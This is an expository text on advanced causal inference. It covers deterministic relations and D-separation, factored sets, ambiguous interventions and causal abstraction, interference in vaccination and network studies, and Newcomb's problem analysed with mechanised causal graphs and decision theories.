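Many processes are also subject to constant small random shocks, which researchers describe with stochastic differential equations. A graph for such a process can represent the whole history of each variable as one node. If anxiety affects accidents only through insomnia, the graph implies that someone who knew a person's full history of insomnia would learn nothing more about their accidents from their history of anxiety. Kalinin reports that Philip Boeken and Mooij have proved that sigma-separation and the do-calculus apply to these graphs if the equations meet certain solvability conditions. When the shocks are simply added to the equations, the stronger d-separation test is also valid,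 even if the graph contains loops.

Another kind of graph describes events, such as infections and the start of treatment. It leaves out the arrow from A to B if the past of A makes no difference to the rate at which B occurs, given the past of everything else. This property is called **local independence**, and it can hold in one direction but not the other. If infections lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics, and antibiotics prevent further infections, the graph has arrows in both directions. To estimate the two influences separately, a researcher needs to know when each event happened, not just whether each patient has ever had an infection or taken antibiotics.

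## Deterministic relations, undirected association and levels of description

Data sets often contain variables computed from other variables. For example, a total is the sum of its parts, and a baby's birth weight determines whether doctors classify the baby as unusually large. Such relations have no error term, and they cause errors in methods that infer a graph from independences.

Gorbach and colleagues give a small example. C₂ and C₃ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and

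$$C_1 = C_2 + C_3, \qquad C_4 = C_2 - C_3$$

In the graph, C₂ and C₃ each have an arrow to C₁ and an arrow to C₄. C₁ and C₄ are independent, although one would expect them to be related because the paths C₁ ← C₂ → C₄ and C₁ ← C₃ → C₄ are both open. Their covariance is the variance of C₂ minus the variance of C₃, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent.

The PC algorithm would fail on these data. It would find that C₁ is independent of C₄ and that C₂ is independent of C₃, and it would join the other four pairs in a square. Each variable's two neighbours are independent but become dependent when one conditions on that variable, so all four variables look like colliders and every edge needs an arrowhead at both ends, which no DAG allows. The data also don't determine which pair came first, because C₁ and C₄ could just as well be the independent inputs,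 with C₂ = (C₁ + C₄)/2 and C₃ = (C₁ − C₄)/2.

C₁ and C₄ are independent because of cancelling paths, not determinism. Their independence would disappear if C₂ varied more than C₃, and would survive if C₁ and C₄ each had some independent noise. Determinism does produce another independence in the example. Anyone who knows C₁ and C₄ can calculate C₂ and C₃, so C₂ and C₃ are independent given C₁ and C₄, whatever their variances. D-separation doesn't imply this, because C₁ and C₄ are colliders.

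An investigator who already knows the covariates has an easier task. Gorbach and colleagues let C₁ influence who gets a treatment and C₄ influence the outcome, and set the treatment's true effect to −2. A regression that includes C₂ and C₃ recovers this effect. Including C₁ and C₄ as well would add no information, because C₂ and C₃ determine them.

### A list, its mean and an effect of the mean

*Factored space models* (2024), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an argument that needs no coincidence. Take a list of values, their mean, and a noisy effect of the mean. For instance, L could be the exam marks of everyone in a class, M the average mark, and B a bonus that the teacher receives, which depends on the average and on chance. Two independences hold:

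- B is independent of L given M, because the individual marks affect the bonus only through the average.
- B is independent of M given L, because anyone who has all the marks already knows the average.

If a DAG over these three variables has exactly the right independences, it can have no arrow between B and L or between B and M, because no conditioning set can d-separate two variables that an arrow joins. B is then unconnected, so the graph implies that the bonus is independent of the marks, which is false. Bidirected edges don't help, because no conditioning set can block them either.

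The natural graph, L → M → B (marks, average, bonus), satisfies the Markov condition but not faithfulness, because it doesn't imply that B and M are independent given L. The example also violates positivity, because each list of marks has only one average. If every combination of values were possible, the two independences (B from M given L, and B from L given M) would together make the bonus independent of the marks and the average.

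### D-separation with a capital D

If a graph records which of its variables are deterministic, a stronger test than d-separation can use this information. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl published the test in 1990 as **D-separation**, with a capital D. Shachter (2013) defines it in two steps in *Bayes-Ball*. A conditioning set C determines a variable if the variable is in C, or if it is marked as deterministic and C determines all of its parents. C then blocks a path if it determines any non-collider on the path, including either endpoint. The rule for colliders is the same as in d-separation.

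Wellman (2013), in *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, has a graph in which this makes a difference. Let Z be a baby's birth weight, W the label "unusually large", X an extra blood test and Y a longer stay in hospital:

$$Z \rightarrow W, \qquad X \leftarrow W \rightarrow Y$$

Ordinary d-separation leaves the path between the test and the stay open given birth weight, because the label is not in the conditioning set. But birth weight determines the label, so among babies of exactly the same weight the label is constant and the test doesn't help predict the stay. D-separation (with a capital D), which accounts for deterministic relations, correctly identifies this independence.

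Under Shachter's definition, D-separation covers the example of the list and its mean, although *Factored space models* states that it does not. If M is marked as deterministic in L → M → B, then L determines M, which is one end of the path M → B, so conditioning on L blocks that path. Conditioning on M blocks the path from L to B as usual. The marked graph therefore has both independences.

D-separation does miss determination that runs against the arrows. Suppose the class has only two students and the graph shows their marks separately. If the average is 65 and one student got 70, the other must have got 60. D-separation cannot use this because it works only from parents to children. For the same reason, it misses the fact that C₁ and C₄ fix C₂ and C₃. By Shachter's theorem, D-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph and the list of deterministic variables. Working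 from children to parents also requires knowing the function. If the graph showed the highest mark instead of the average, and both that mark and one student's mark were 70, we would know only that the other student got 70 or less.

### Effects that determinism makes identifiable

A deterministic relation can also help an investigator. Suppose a hospital uses an unpublished rule to sort patients into risk categories by their test results. The category influences which drug a doctor prescribes and how closely the nurses watch the patient, and both affect recovery. An investigator has everyone's test results, drug and recovery, but not their category. If the category also depended on chance, it would be an unobserved common cause of drug and recovery, and the drug's effect would not be identifiable. Since the test results determine the category, patients with the same results are in the same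 category, so adjusting for the results gives the correct effect.

The investigator needs to know only that the hospital has a rule, not what the rule is. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, develop this idea into a general method. The method, as described in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024), removes deterministic variables from the graph and then applies the usual tests for identifiability to the smaller graph. In the hospital example, removing the category leaves arrows from the test results to the drug and to recovery, and the back-door criterion applies.

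A deterministic relation makes some combinations of values impossible, so positivity cannot hold across all the variables. Chen and Darwiche therefore consider weaker requirements, such as positivity for only the variables that are not deterministic. These can also fail. If doctors always followed the category, all patients with the same test results would get the same drug, and the data would contain no similar patients on a different drug to compare them with.

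### Factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) presents an approach without arrows. It represents a finite set of possible outcomes as a product of **factors**, which are independent of one another. Choosing one value for each factor picks out exactly one outcome. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups. The approach resembles an independent-errors model, except that no variable has its own equation.

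The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common (the 2021 paper calls them "orthogonal"). One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

An example that Garrabrant adapts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how this works. A machine prints symbols that are either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. The percentages are hypothetical:

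| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56% | 14% |
| Green | 24% | 6% |

A symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Any two of colour, number and this label determine the third, so logic doesn't make colour and number more basic than the label, though they seem so. The probabilities do distinguish them in an example where 80% of the symbols in each colour are 0. Colour and number are then independent, but the label is related to colour, because 80% of blue symbols are bleen and only 20% of green ones are.

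Colour is a function of the label and the number, so every factor in colour's history must be in the label's history or the number's. Colour is independent of number, so unless this is a coincidence, their histories share no factors. All of colour's factors must therefore be in the label's history, and by the same argument, so must all of number's. Colour and number therefore each come before the label.

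The PC algorithm would draw the same conclusion from these three variables, since the label would appear as a collider, but someone would first have to choose them. Even four outcomes can be sorted into groups in 14 ways, not counting the one that puts them all together, and many of the resulting variables determine one another. Garrabrant wants to consider all of these variables at once, so the method has to handle determinism.

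Conditioning can stop factors from varying independently. The only bleen symbols are blue 0 and green 1, and combining the colour of the first with the number of the second gives blue 1, which is not bleen. The history of a variable under a condition is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines the variable when the condition holds and that can be recombined freely with the remaining factors without breaking the condition. Given the label, the histories of colour and number each include both factors, so colour and number are dependent. This is how factored sets reproduce the behaviour of colliders.

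Garrabrant proves that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. *Factored space models* shows that a theorem of this kind generalises the corresponding theorem for d-separation. In a DAG, a variable's history consists of its own source of randomness and those of its ancestors, so two variables with no common ancestor have separate histories.

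For the exam marks, one factor is the list of marks and the other is the chance element in the bonus. Given the average, the list still depends only on the first factor and the bonus only on the second, so the two are independent. Given the list, the average is constant and its history is empty, so it is independent of the bonus, and this follows without marking the average as deterministic.

Factored sets cannot represent every pattern of independence either. In the opening example, C₁ can be computed from C₂ and C₄, or from C₃ and C₄. If C₁ has no factor in common with C₄, all its factors must be in the histories of both C₂ and C₃. But C₂ and C₃ are independent too, so they should have no factor in common, and C₁ would then have no factors. Garrabrant acknowledges a similar problem when four outcomes are equally likely. If a quarter of the symbols were of each kind, the label would be independent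 of colour and of number, and no choice of factors could make all three pairs structurally independent.

Compared with Pearl's framework, the main thing missing is a general account of interventions. *Factored space models* defines no intervention operator, so it has no counterpart of the do-calculus. The 2021 paper defines a kind of surgery on outcomes, but it gives a unique result only for variables that determine every factor in their history. For example, changing the colour of a blue 0 gives a green 0, but changing it from bleen to grue could give either a green 0 or a blue 1. The paper also leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide, from a list of independences, whether one variable must come before another.

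### Association without direction

Some variables are related although nobody would say that one causes the other. Gorbach and colleagues give an example from forestry in which four trees stand at the corners of a square and their volumes, C₁ to C₄, are jointly normal. The volumes of neighbouring trees are more strongly correlated than those of trees at opposite corners. In one version, the correlation is 0.5 for each neighbouring pair and 0.37 for each opposite pair (C₁ and C₄, C₂ and C₃).

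With these values, each tree is independent of the opposite one given the other two. A DAG that represents this must join the trees along the sides but not the diagonals. But any acyclic graph has a variable with no outgoing arrows. Both neighbours of that tree would point to it, making it a collider. Conditioning on it would then connect the two neighbours, which are opposite each other. So no DAG over the four trees implies both independences and nothing more. A graph that also joins the opposite corners can fit the correlations, as it can fit any normal data, but the independences would then be coincidences.

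A researcher can still estimate the effect of partial harvesting, A, on later growth, Y. In the example, C₁ and C₂ affect both A and Y, and the true effect of A on Y is −2. As with two covariates in a loop, the researcher can adjust for all four volumes without saying how they are related, or merge them into one node, C, with the arrows C → A, C → Y and A → Y.

A **cluster DAG** treats groups of variables as single nodes. An arrow from one group to another means that some member of the first may affect some member of the second. Some groupings fail because merging creates a loop. In the smoking example, genotype affects smoking and smoking affects tar, so a node containing both genotype and tar would be a cause and an effect of smoking. Merging also discards information, since the single node C no longer shows that measuring C₁ and C₂ would be enough. Gorbach and colleagues add that an existing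 method for clustering variables covers only directed graphs, so undirected relations like those between the trees need a new one.

Grouping variables can also keep deterministic relations from interfering with the search for a causal graph. Temperatures at neighbouring points on a climate map are almost identical, so each nearly determines the other. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the individual points in such cases but hold between regions. A search for arrows between regions may therefore succeed where a search among the points would not.

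### Variables that can be set in more than one way

A merged node keeps all the values of its members. Researchers more often replace several quantities with a single summary, which can make an intervention ambiguous. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed an example in 2004. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which was thought to lower it. Suppose that the risk, as a percentage, is

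$$10 + 0.1 \times \text{LDL} - 0.1 \times \text{HDL}$$

A person with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a disease risk of 18%. Raising the total to 200 increases the risk to 20% if the extra 20 is LDL, but reduces it to 16% if it is HDL. P(disease | do(total = 200)) therefore has no single value, and two trials could reach opposite conclusions if one changed people's LDL and the other their HDL.

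The problem would not be visible in observational data. If LDL and HDL vary independently, with standard deviations of 30 and 10, regressing risk on total cholesterol gives a slope of 0.08, which is positive because most of the variation in the total comes from LDL. This slope correctly predicts how risk differs between people with different totals. But changing the total through either LDL or HDL does not have that effect, even though nothing confounds the relation.

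The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a similar point about body mass index (BMI) in 2008. A person 1.75 metres tall with a BMI of 30 has to lose about 15 kilograms to reach 25. Diet, exercise, surgery and smoking can all reduce weight, but they affect lifespan differently. Hernán and Taubman concluded that "the effect of BMI on mortality" is ill-defined until somebody specifies the intervention.

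In his reply, Pearl again separates the definition of an effect from the means of producing it. Diet and smoking are separate variables, and the model can include arrows from each to obesity as well as arrows for their other effects. This accounts for side effects such as lung damage from smoking, but not for a summary measure whose components act differently. If fat and muscle have opposite effects on survival, two people with the same BMI but different proportions of each have different prospects, and no equation with BMI as its only measure of the body can be right for both. Pearl's answer works for BMI only if body composition doesn't matter or the model includes it separately.

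An intervention can be ambiguous even when every variable is a single physical quantity, as with heating a gas. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, works through the case of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Three laws describe it once the water level has settled:

- Outflow equals inflow.
- Outflow equals the area of the drain times the square root of the pressure there.
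- Pressure equals depth times the strength of gravity.

With an inflow of 2, and with drain area and gravity both equal to 1, the outflow is 2, the pressure is 4 and the depth is 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1, and each overrides a different law:

| Intervention | Law that it overrides | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down to a height of 1, so that it overflows | Outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 |
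| Close the drain and divert the inflow to the outlet once the depth is 1 | The drain law | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at a height of 1 and keep it completely full | The pressure law | 2 | 4 |

A structural causal model ties each equation to one variable, so do(depth = 1) can replace only one of the three laws. Mooij draws a graph with separate nodes for variables and equations, and requires each intervention to specify the equation it replaces as well as the variable and its value. The order in which the equations can be solved then gives the direction of causation. In the undisturbed tub, inflow determines outflow, which determines pressure, which determines depth. In the overflowing tub, depth determines pressure, which determines outflow.

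Mooij also gives a separation test for these graphs. It treats equations that must be solved together much as sigma-separation treats a loop, and determined variables block paths as they do in D-separation. One can use the test to derive which quantities stay the same under a change. For example, moving the bathtub to Mars would make the water deeper but would not change the pressure or the outflow. The test also shows that overflowing tubs of different heights have the same relation between pressure and outflow.

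### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

A summary can still be a good causal variable. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues set out conditions for this in 2017, which *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post, explains using the cholesterol example. They start with a detailed model and a coarse one, each with a list of allowed interventions. One function, τ, turns detailed values into coarse ones, such as LDL and HDL into their sum. Another, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an **exact transformation** of the detailed one if

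1. for every allowed intervention i on the detailed model,
$$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{do(\omega(i))}$$
2. every allowed coarse intervention corresponds to at least one detailed intervention, and
3. if one detailed intervention does everything that another does and also sets further variables, the corresponding coarse interventions are related in the same way.

Condition 1 requires that intervening on the details and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two models must also match on undisturbed data. Condition 2 excludes coarse interventions that nobody could carry out in the detailed model. Condition 3 keeps the models matching as one adds further interventions.

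Total cholesterol fails condition 1. An intervention do(total = 200) could set LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, or LDL to 130 and HDL to 70. The detailed model gives a risk of 20% for the first and 16% for the second, but the coarse model can give only one risk for do(total = 200). The conflict would disappear if the disease depended only on the total. It would also disappear if every allowed intervention set HDL to 50, because a total of 200 would then always mean an LDL of 150. Whether a summary is suitable therefore depends on the outcome and the available interventions.

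The detailed model can also describe a process over time, and the summary can be the values at which that process settles. Rubenstein and colleagues show that for a linear process, the detailed model can be acyclic while its exact transformation contains a loop. The loop between anxiety and insomnia could arise this way from a chain of influences that each take a day.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised the definition as too permissive. They gave examples of exact transformations that produce a model no simpler than the original, and proposed three stricter definitions of abstraction. In practice the definition can also be too demanding, since few summaries agree perfectly with the details. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore include approximate transformations in their theory.

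All these definitions compare a coarse model with a detailed one that the investigator already trusts. An LDL level is itself a summary, since many different arrangements of particles can give the same level. According to the forum post, the comparison can stop at a variable if experiments have given consistent results for different ways of producing the same value. If a diet and a drug lower LDL by the same amount and reduce heart disease equally, that is evidence for treating LDL as one variable. If their effects on heart disease differ, LDL may need to be divided further, or one of the treatments may affect the heart by another route.

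## Interacting units and predicted choices

A causal graph normally describes one unit, such as a patient, and the data are assumed to come from many units that do not affect one another. Vaccination violates this assumption, because one person's vaccine can protect somebody else. Interventions are also normally assumed to come from outside the graph, so no variable in it depends on a prediction of them. This assumption fails when someone can predict the choice that sets a variable.

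### When one person's treatment affects another

**Interference** occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. A person's potential outcome Y(1) then has no definite value, because it also depends on who else gets the treatment. Wang and colleagues note that the standard potential-outcome approach rules out interference by assumption.

Suppose that two people share each household, and that a person's chance of catching flu over the winter is as follows (the figures are hypothetical):

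| | Housemate unvaccinated | Housemate vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Person unvaccinated | 40% | 20% |
| Person vaccinated | 12% | 4% |

If a trial decides by coin toss whether to vaccinate each person, 30% of the unvaccinated and 8% of the vaccinated catch flu, a difference of 22 percentage points. But vaccinating everybody instead of nobody would cut the rate from 40% to 4%, or by 36 points. The trial is unconfounded, but half of its unvaccinated people have a housemate whose vaccine protects them. The difference also depends on the share of people vaccinated, and would be 17.2 points if the trial vaccinated 90%.

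A graph can represent interference if it covers the whole household. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for the two people's vaccinations and Y₁ and Y₂ for their illnesses. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, draw arrows from each person's treatment to both outcomes:

$$A_1 \rightarrow Y_1, \qquad A_1 \rightarrow Y_2, \qquad A_2 \rightarrow Y_1, \qquad A_2 \rightarrow Y_2$$

The household is now the unit, and the back-door criterion works as before, but a researcher may need to adjust for the housemate's covariates too. Suppose each person's age affects their own decision to get vaccinated and both people's risk of flu. The path from A₂ through the second person's age to Y₁ is then open, so estimating the effect of both vaccinations on Y₁ requires adjusting for both ages. If each person's age affects only their own vaccination and illness, adjusting for the first person's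 age is enough.

This approach becomes impractical in larger groups. With 20 people, each person has 2²⁰ potential outcomes, more than a million. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) reviews two ways of reducing the number. An interference graph records who can affect whom, and an exposure mapping summarises the treatments of those people. If a person's outcome depends only on their own vaccination and that of five friends, they have 64 potential outcomes, or 12 if only the number of vaccinated friends matters. Both simplifications are assumptions that researchers need to justify, just as they need to justify leaving an arrow out of a causal graph.

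### Three kinds of interference

Ogburn and VanderWeele distinguish three ways in which one person's treatment can affect another's outcome:

- **Direct interference** does not pass through the first person's outcome. Somebody who gets cooking classes and vouchers for fresh food may also improve a housemate's diet, and so lower the housemate's cholesterol.
- **Contagion** does pass through the first person's outcome. A vaccine that keeps one person from catching flu also keeps that person from passing it on.
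- **Allocational interference** arises when the treatment puts people into groups whose members affect one another, as when a school assigns children to classrooms.

They call the whole effect of other people's treatment, whatever the route, the **spillover effect**. Bhadra and Schweinberger use "spillover" only for the direct route. In the table, vaccinating the housemate has a spillover effect of 20 points on an unvaccinated person and 8 points on a vaccinated one.

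Contagion is a form of feedback, so the graph needs a separate node for each person's illness on each day. If a researcher records only how many days each person was ill over the winter, the unrecorded daily illnesses are hidden common causes of both people's totals.

A flu vaccine can protect the recipient's housemate by preventing the recipient's illness or by making that illness less infectious. Separating these two effects is a mediation problem. Suppose the housemate is unvaccinated and housebound, and can catch flu only from the recipient. The vaccine cuts the recipient's chance of flu from 40% to 10%, and cuts the chance that an infected recipient passes it on from 50% to 20%. The housemate's risk falls from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% to 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Preventing illness accounts for 15 of these 18 percentage points, since (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.15, and reducing infectiousness accounts for the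 other 3, since 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03. These are a natural indirect effect and a natural direct effect, respectively, so the calculation needs the same cross-world assumptions as before.

If the second person also goes out, a researcher cannot separate the two effects, even with a record of who fell ill first. The vaccine affects the date of the household's first infection, which affects who falls ill first and how much of the winter is left for the other person to catch flu. The date is therefore a mediator-outcome confounder that the treatment affects. Ogburn and VanderWeele suggest following each household for a fixed number of days after its first infection. This works if the chance of catching flu from an infected housemate stays the same throughout the winter.

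### One connected network

Households provide many separate units, but a social network may link everybody directly or indirectly. The whole network is then one unit, and the data contain a single draw from its distribution. The definition of identifiability used so far assumes that this distribution is known, but one draw provides very little information about it.

Ogburn, Sofrygin and colleagues (2017), in *Causal inference for social network data*, make progress by assuming that the same equation determines everybody's outcome from their own and their friends' treatments and covariates. Each person then provides information about the same function. Their main result also requires that

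- the recorded covariates account for all confounding,
- the data include every tie through which people affect one another,
- unrecorded similarities extend no further than friends of friends, and
- K²/n approaches zero as the network grows, where n is the number of people and K is the largest number of ties anyone has.

The estimate is then approximately normally distributed in large networks. The n people provide roughly as much information as between n/K² and n independent observations, where K is the largest number of ties any person has. For 10,000 people with at most 20 ties each, the range is 25 to 10,000. If one person has 100 ties, the lower limit falls to 1. Real networks often contain a few extremely well-connected people, whom the method has to leave out. Ogburn and colleagues also admit that the limit on unrecorded similarities is probably unrealistic.

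Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported in 2007 and 2008 that obesity and smoking appear to spread through social ties. But people also befriend others who resemble them, a tendency called homophily, which makes contagion hard to identify. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that when outcomes are measured at only one time, nobody can tell which of two friends influenced the other, or whether something unrecorded influenced both.

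Repeated measurements don't always solve this. In an example from Ogburn and VanderWeele, beliefs about smoking spread between friends and each person's beliefs determine whether they smoke. One person's smoking then predicts a friend's later smoking without affecting it. Getting the first person to quit would not change whether the friend smokes unless it also changed the first person's beliefs.

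*Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) estimates the overall effect of everyone's treatments without trying to isolate contagion, which is harder. Its main method still assumes that, given the covariates, who gets treated is independent of who forms ties with whom.

### How large an experiment must be

Even when an experimenter can assign every treatment, some questions need far more data than others. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) separates comparisons between fixed situations from comparisons averaged over a policy. In the household example, vaccinating a person whose housemate is unvaccinated lowers that person's risk by 28 points. This compares two fixed situations. The trial's 22-point reduction is an average over a policy in which a coin toss decides whether the housemate is vaccinated.

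Suppose everybody has ten friends who can affect them. The fixed comparison requires vaccinated people with no vaccinated friends. If coin tosses decide who is vaccinated, a person is in this situation with probability (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. With 20 friends, the probability is about 1 in 2.1 million. Other people's outcomes don't help unless the researcher assumes something about how risk changes with the number of vaccinated friends. Karwa and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this problem, so the sample needed can grow exponentially with the number of friends. If the experiment assigns treatments as the policy would, every outcome helps to estimate the policy average, and a sample that grows polynomially with the number of friends can be enough.

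Experimenters can estimate fixed comparisons more precisely by using the network in the design. They can choose a set of people, no two of whom are friends, randomise vaccination among them, and leave everybody else unvaccinated. One way is to put the whole population in random order and choose those who come before all their friends. A person with ten friends then has a 1 in 11 chance of being chosen and a 1 in 22 chance of being vaccinated, compared with 1 in 2,048 before. Karwa and colleagues show that with designs of this general type, the variance grows only polynomially with the largest number of friends, whatever the network. Randomising whole clusters of connected people, a common alternative, can still make it grow exponentially in the worst case.

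### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted you would take that box alone.

Conditioning on the choice favours taking one box:

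$$E[\text{payoff} \mid \text{one box}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$
$$E[\text{payoff} \mid \text{both}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

When the calculation uses the do-operator, taking both boxes is better. Setting the choice from outside does not change what is in the boxes, so taking both adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Causal decision theory uses this calculation, while evidential decision theory uses the first one, which conditions on the choice.

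MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the problem with the agent's disposition as a common cause:

$$\text{choice} \leftarrow \text{disposition} \rightarrow \text{prediction} \rightarrow \text{payoff} \leftarrow \text{choice}$$

Like the genotype in the smoking example, the disposition creates a back-door path from the choice to the payoff. Adjusting for the prediction blocks that path. Among people whose opaque box was full, those who took both boxes left with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000,000. Among people whose opaque box was empty, those who took both left with $1,000 and the others with nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each group, as the do-operator implies.

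### Is a choice an intervention?

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that both sides can follow the same rule, maximising the expected payoff given the choice, and still disagree about whether the choice is an intervention. Dawid's intervention variable F makes this disagreement precise. If F is idle, the choice arises from the agent's disposition, as past choices did, and the figures of $990,000 and $11,000 are correct. If F sets the choice, the choice carries no information about the prediction, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

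On this reading, an agent who is unsure whether the choice is an intervention can average the two cases. Let q be the probability that it is, and assume q is the same for both options. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $979,000 if the choice is not an intervention and loses $1,000 if it is, so taking both is better only if q is above about 99.9%. Few people could be that confident that their choice is unaffected by the disposition the predictor studied.

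A defender of taking both boxes can reject this calculation. On the interventionist view, treating a choice as an intervention means comparing options by what they would bring about, while holding fixed whatever they cannot change. This does not assume that the choice has no causes. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so the choice cannot change them. Suppose, similarly, that smoking were harmless and the genotype caused both smoking and cancer. Quitting would be evidence of a favorable genotype but would not change the genotype, so someone who enjoyed smoking would have no reason to quit.

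People who take one box usually end up much richer than people who take both, and defenders of one-boxing ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The interventionist can reply that this comparison is confounded, because the predictor filled the boxes differently for the two groups.

An experiment could check the $1,000 difference by assigning choices at random, but MacDermott and colleagues note that the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. The experiment would therefore not show what happens to people whose choices the predictor can foresee. The interventionist is right that the choice does not affect the contents of the box. But if people could choose their disposition before the prediction, the best choice even under causal decision theory would be to become someone who takes one box.

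### Intervening on the decision procedure

To represent this, MacDermott and colleagues use **mechanised graphs**, which give each variable an extra parent that sets how the variable responds to its other causes. For a decision, this extra parent is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects both the choice and the prediction, so setting the rule to "take one box" gives $990,000 and setting it to "take both" gives $11,000. An intervention on the rule can therefore also favour taking one box.

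A variant of the problem shows that this differs from conditioning on the choice. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that you would take one box on seeing it. Once you see the million, your choice is no further evidence about whether it is there, so taking both boxes comes out better whether you condition on the choice or use do(choice). But a rule of taking one box on seeing the million yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, against $11,000 for a rule of always taking both.

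In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and tell the agent to ask which output would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) writes this as do(FDT(x) = a), where x is the problem and a the action. In Newcomb's problem, the action and the prediction both depend on this output. In the example where smoking is harmless, only the action does, so intervening on the output gives the same result as do(smoking), and the theory permits smoking.

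The difference between a function and one agent's rule matters when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A physical intervention on one player's rule leaves the copy unchanged, so it favours defecting. An intervention on the function that both players run changes both, so it favours cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues compare these approaches:

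| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Playing against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the action | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervene on one agent's rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the function | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The main difficulty is that there is no agreed account of what it means to intervene on a mathematical fact. If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics. Supposing that it returned "defect" is like supposing that 7 × 8 were 54, and one would have to decide whether 8 × 7 would also be 54. Modularity does not help, because mathematical facts do not have separate mechanisms that an intervention could replace one at a time. It is also unclear whether the intervention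 would change a second program that is written differently but always gives the same answers.

MacDermott and colleagues say that people can often imagine such interventions, but that no known method could establish their effects by observation or experiment, even in principle. They suggest that conditioning on the rule can probably replace intervening on it, because conditioning needs only ordinary probabilities and gives the same recommendations in the table. They think the two approaches differ only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the one about harmless smoking.

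Prediction problems can also be inconsistent. If an agent can see the prediction and always does the opposite, no prediction of the action can be accurate. The graph would also contain a loop, since the prediction and the action would depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid both problems by making predictions depend on the agent's rule, such as what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

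### Agents who respond to a changed policy

Mechanised graphs can also represent several agents who adjust to one another. Dadgostari and Nazemi credit Lewis Hammond and colleagues with using these graphs in 2023 to give games a causal interpretation. In these **causal games**, an arrow into an agent's decision rule comes from something the agent takes into account when choosing that rule, such as the payoffs or another agent's rule.

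In the household example, suppose people get vaccinated only if it lowers their own risk by at least 20 percentage points. Vaccination lowers the risk by 28 points if the housemate is unvaccinated but by only 16 if the housemate is vaccinated, so exactly one of them gets vaccinated. If it is the second person, the first has a 20% risk and the second a 12% risk, for a total of 0.32 expected cases per household.

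Now a health authority vaccinates the first person. If the second has already been vaccinated, both risks fall to 4% and the expected number of cases to 0.08. If the second person hears of the plan before deciding, they will stay unvaccinated. The two people's risks are then 12% and 20%, and the expected number of cases is still 0.32.

A graph with only the vaccinations and illnesses has no arrow from A₁ to A₂, so it predicts 0.08 in both cases. The second case looks like a failure of modularity, because intervening on one person's vaccination changes how the other person decides. A causal game represents that change as an effect of one person's decision rule on the other's. An intervention on A₁ after both people have chosen their rules doesn't change the second person's rule. If the intervention is instead on the first person's rule and comes earlier, the second person can choose a different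 rule in response.

The authority could instead change the payoffs, for example by making vaccination more convenient. If people would then accept it for a 10-point reduction in risk, both would get vaccinated and the expected number of cases would be 0.08. All these predictions depend on knowing how people choose. If the second person gets vaccinated every year out of habit, announcing the plan in advance makes no difference, and vaccinating the first person lowers the expected number of cases to 0.08.
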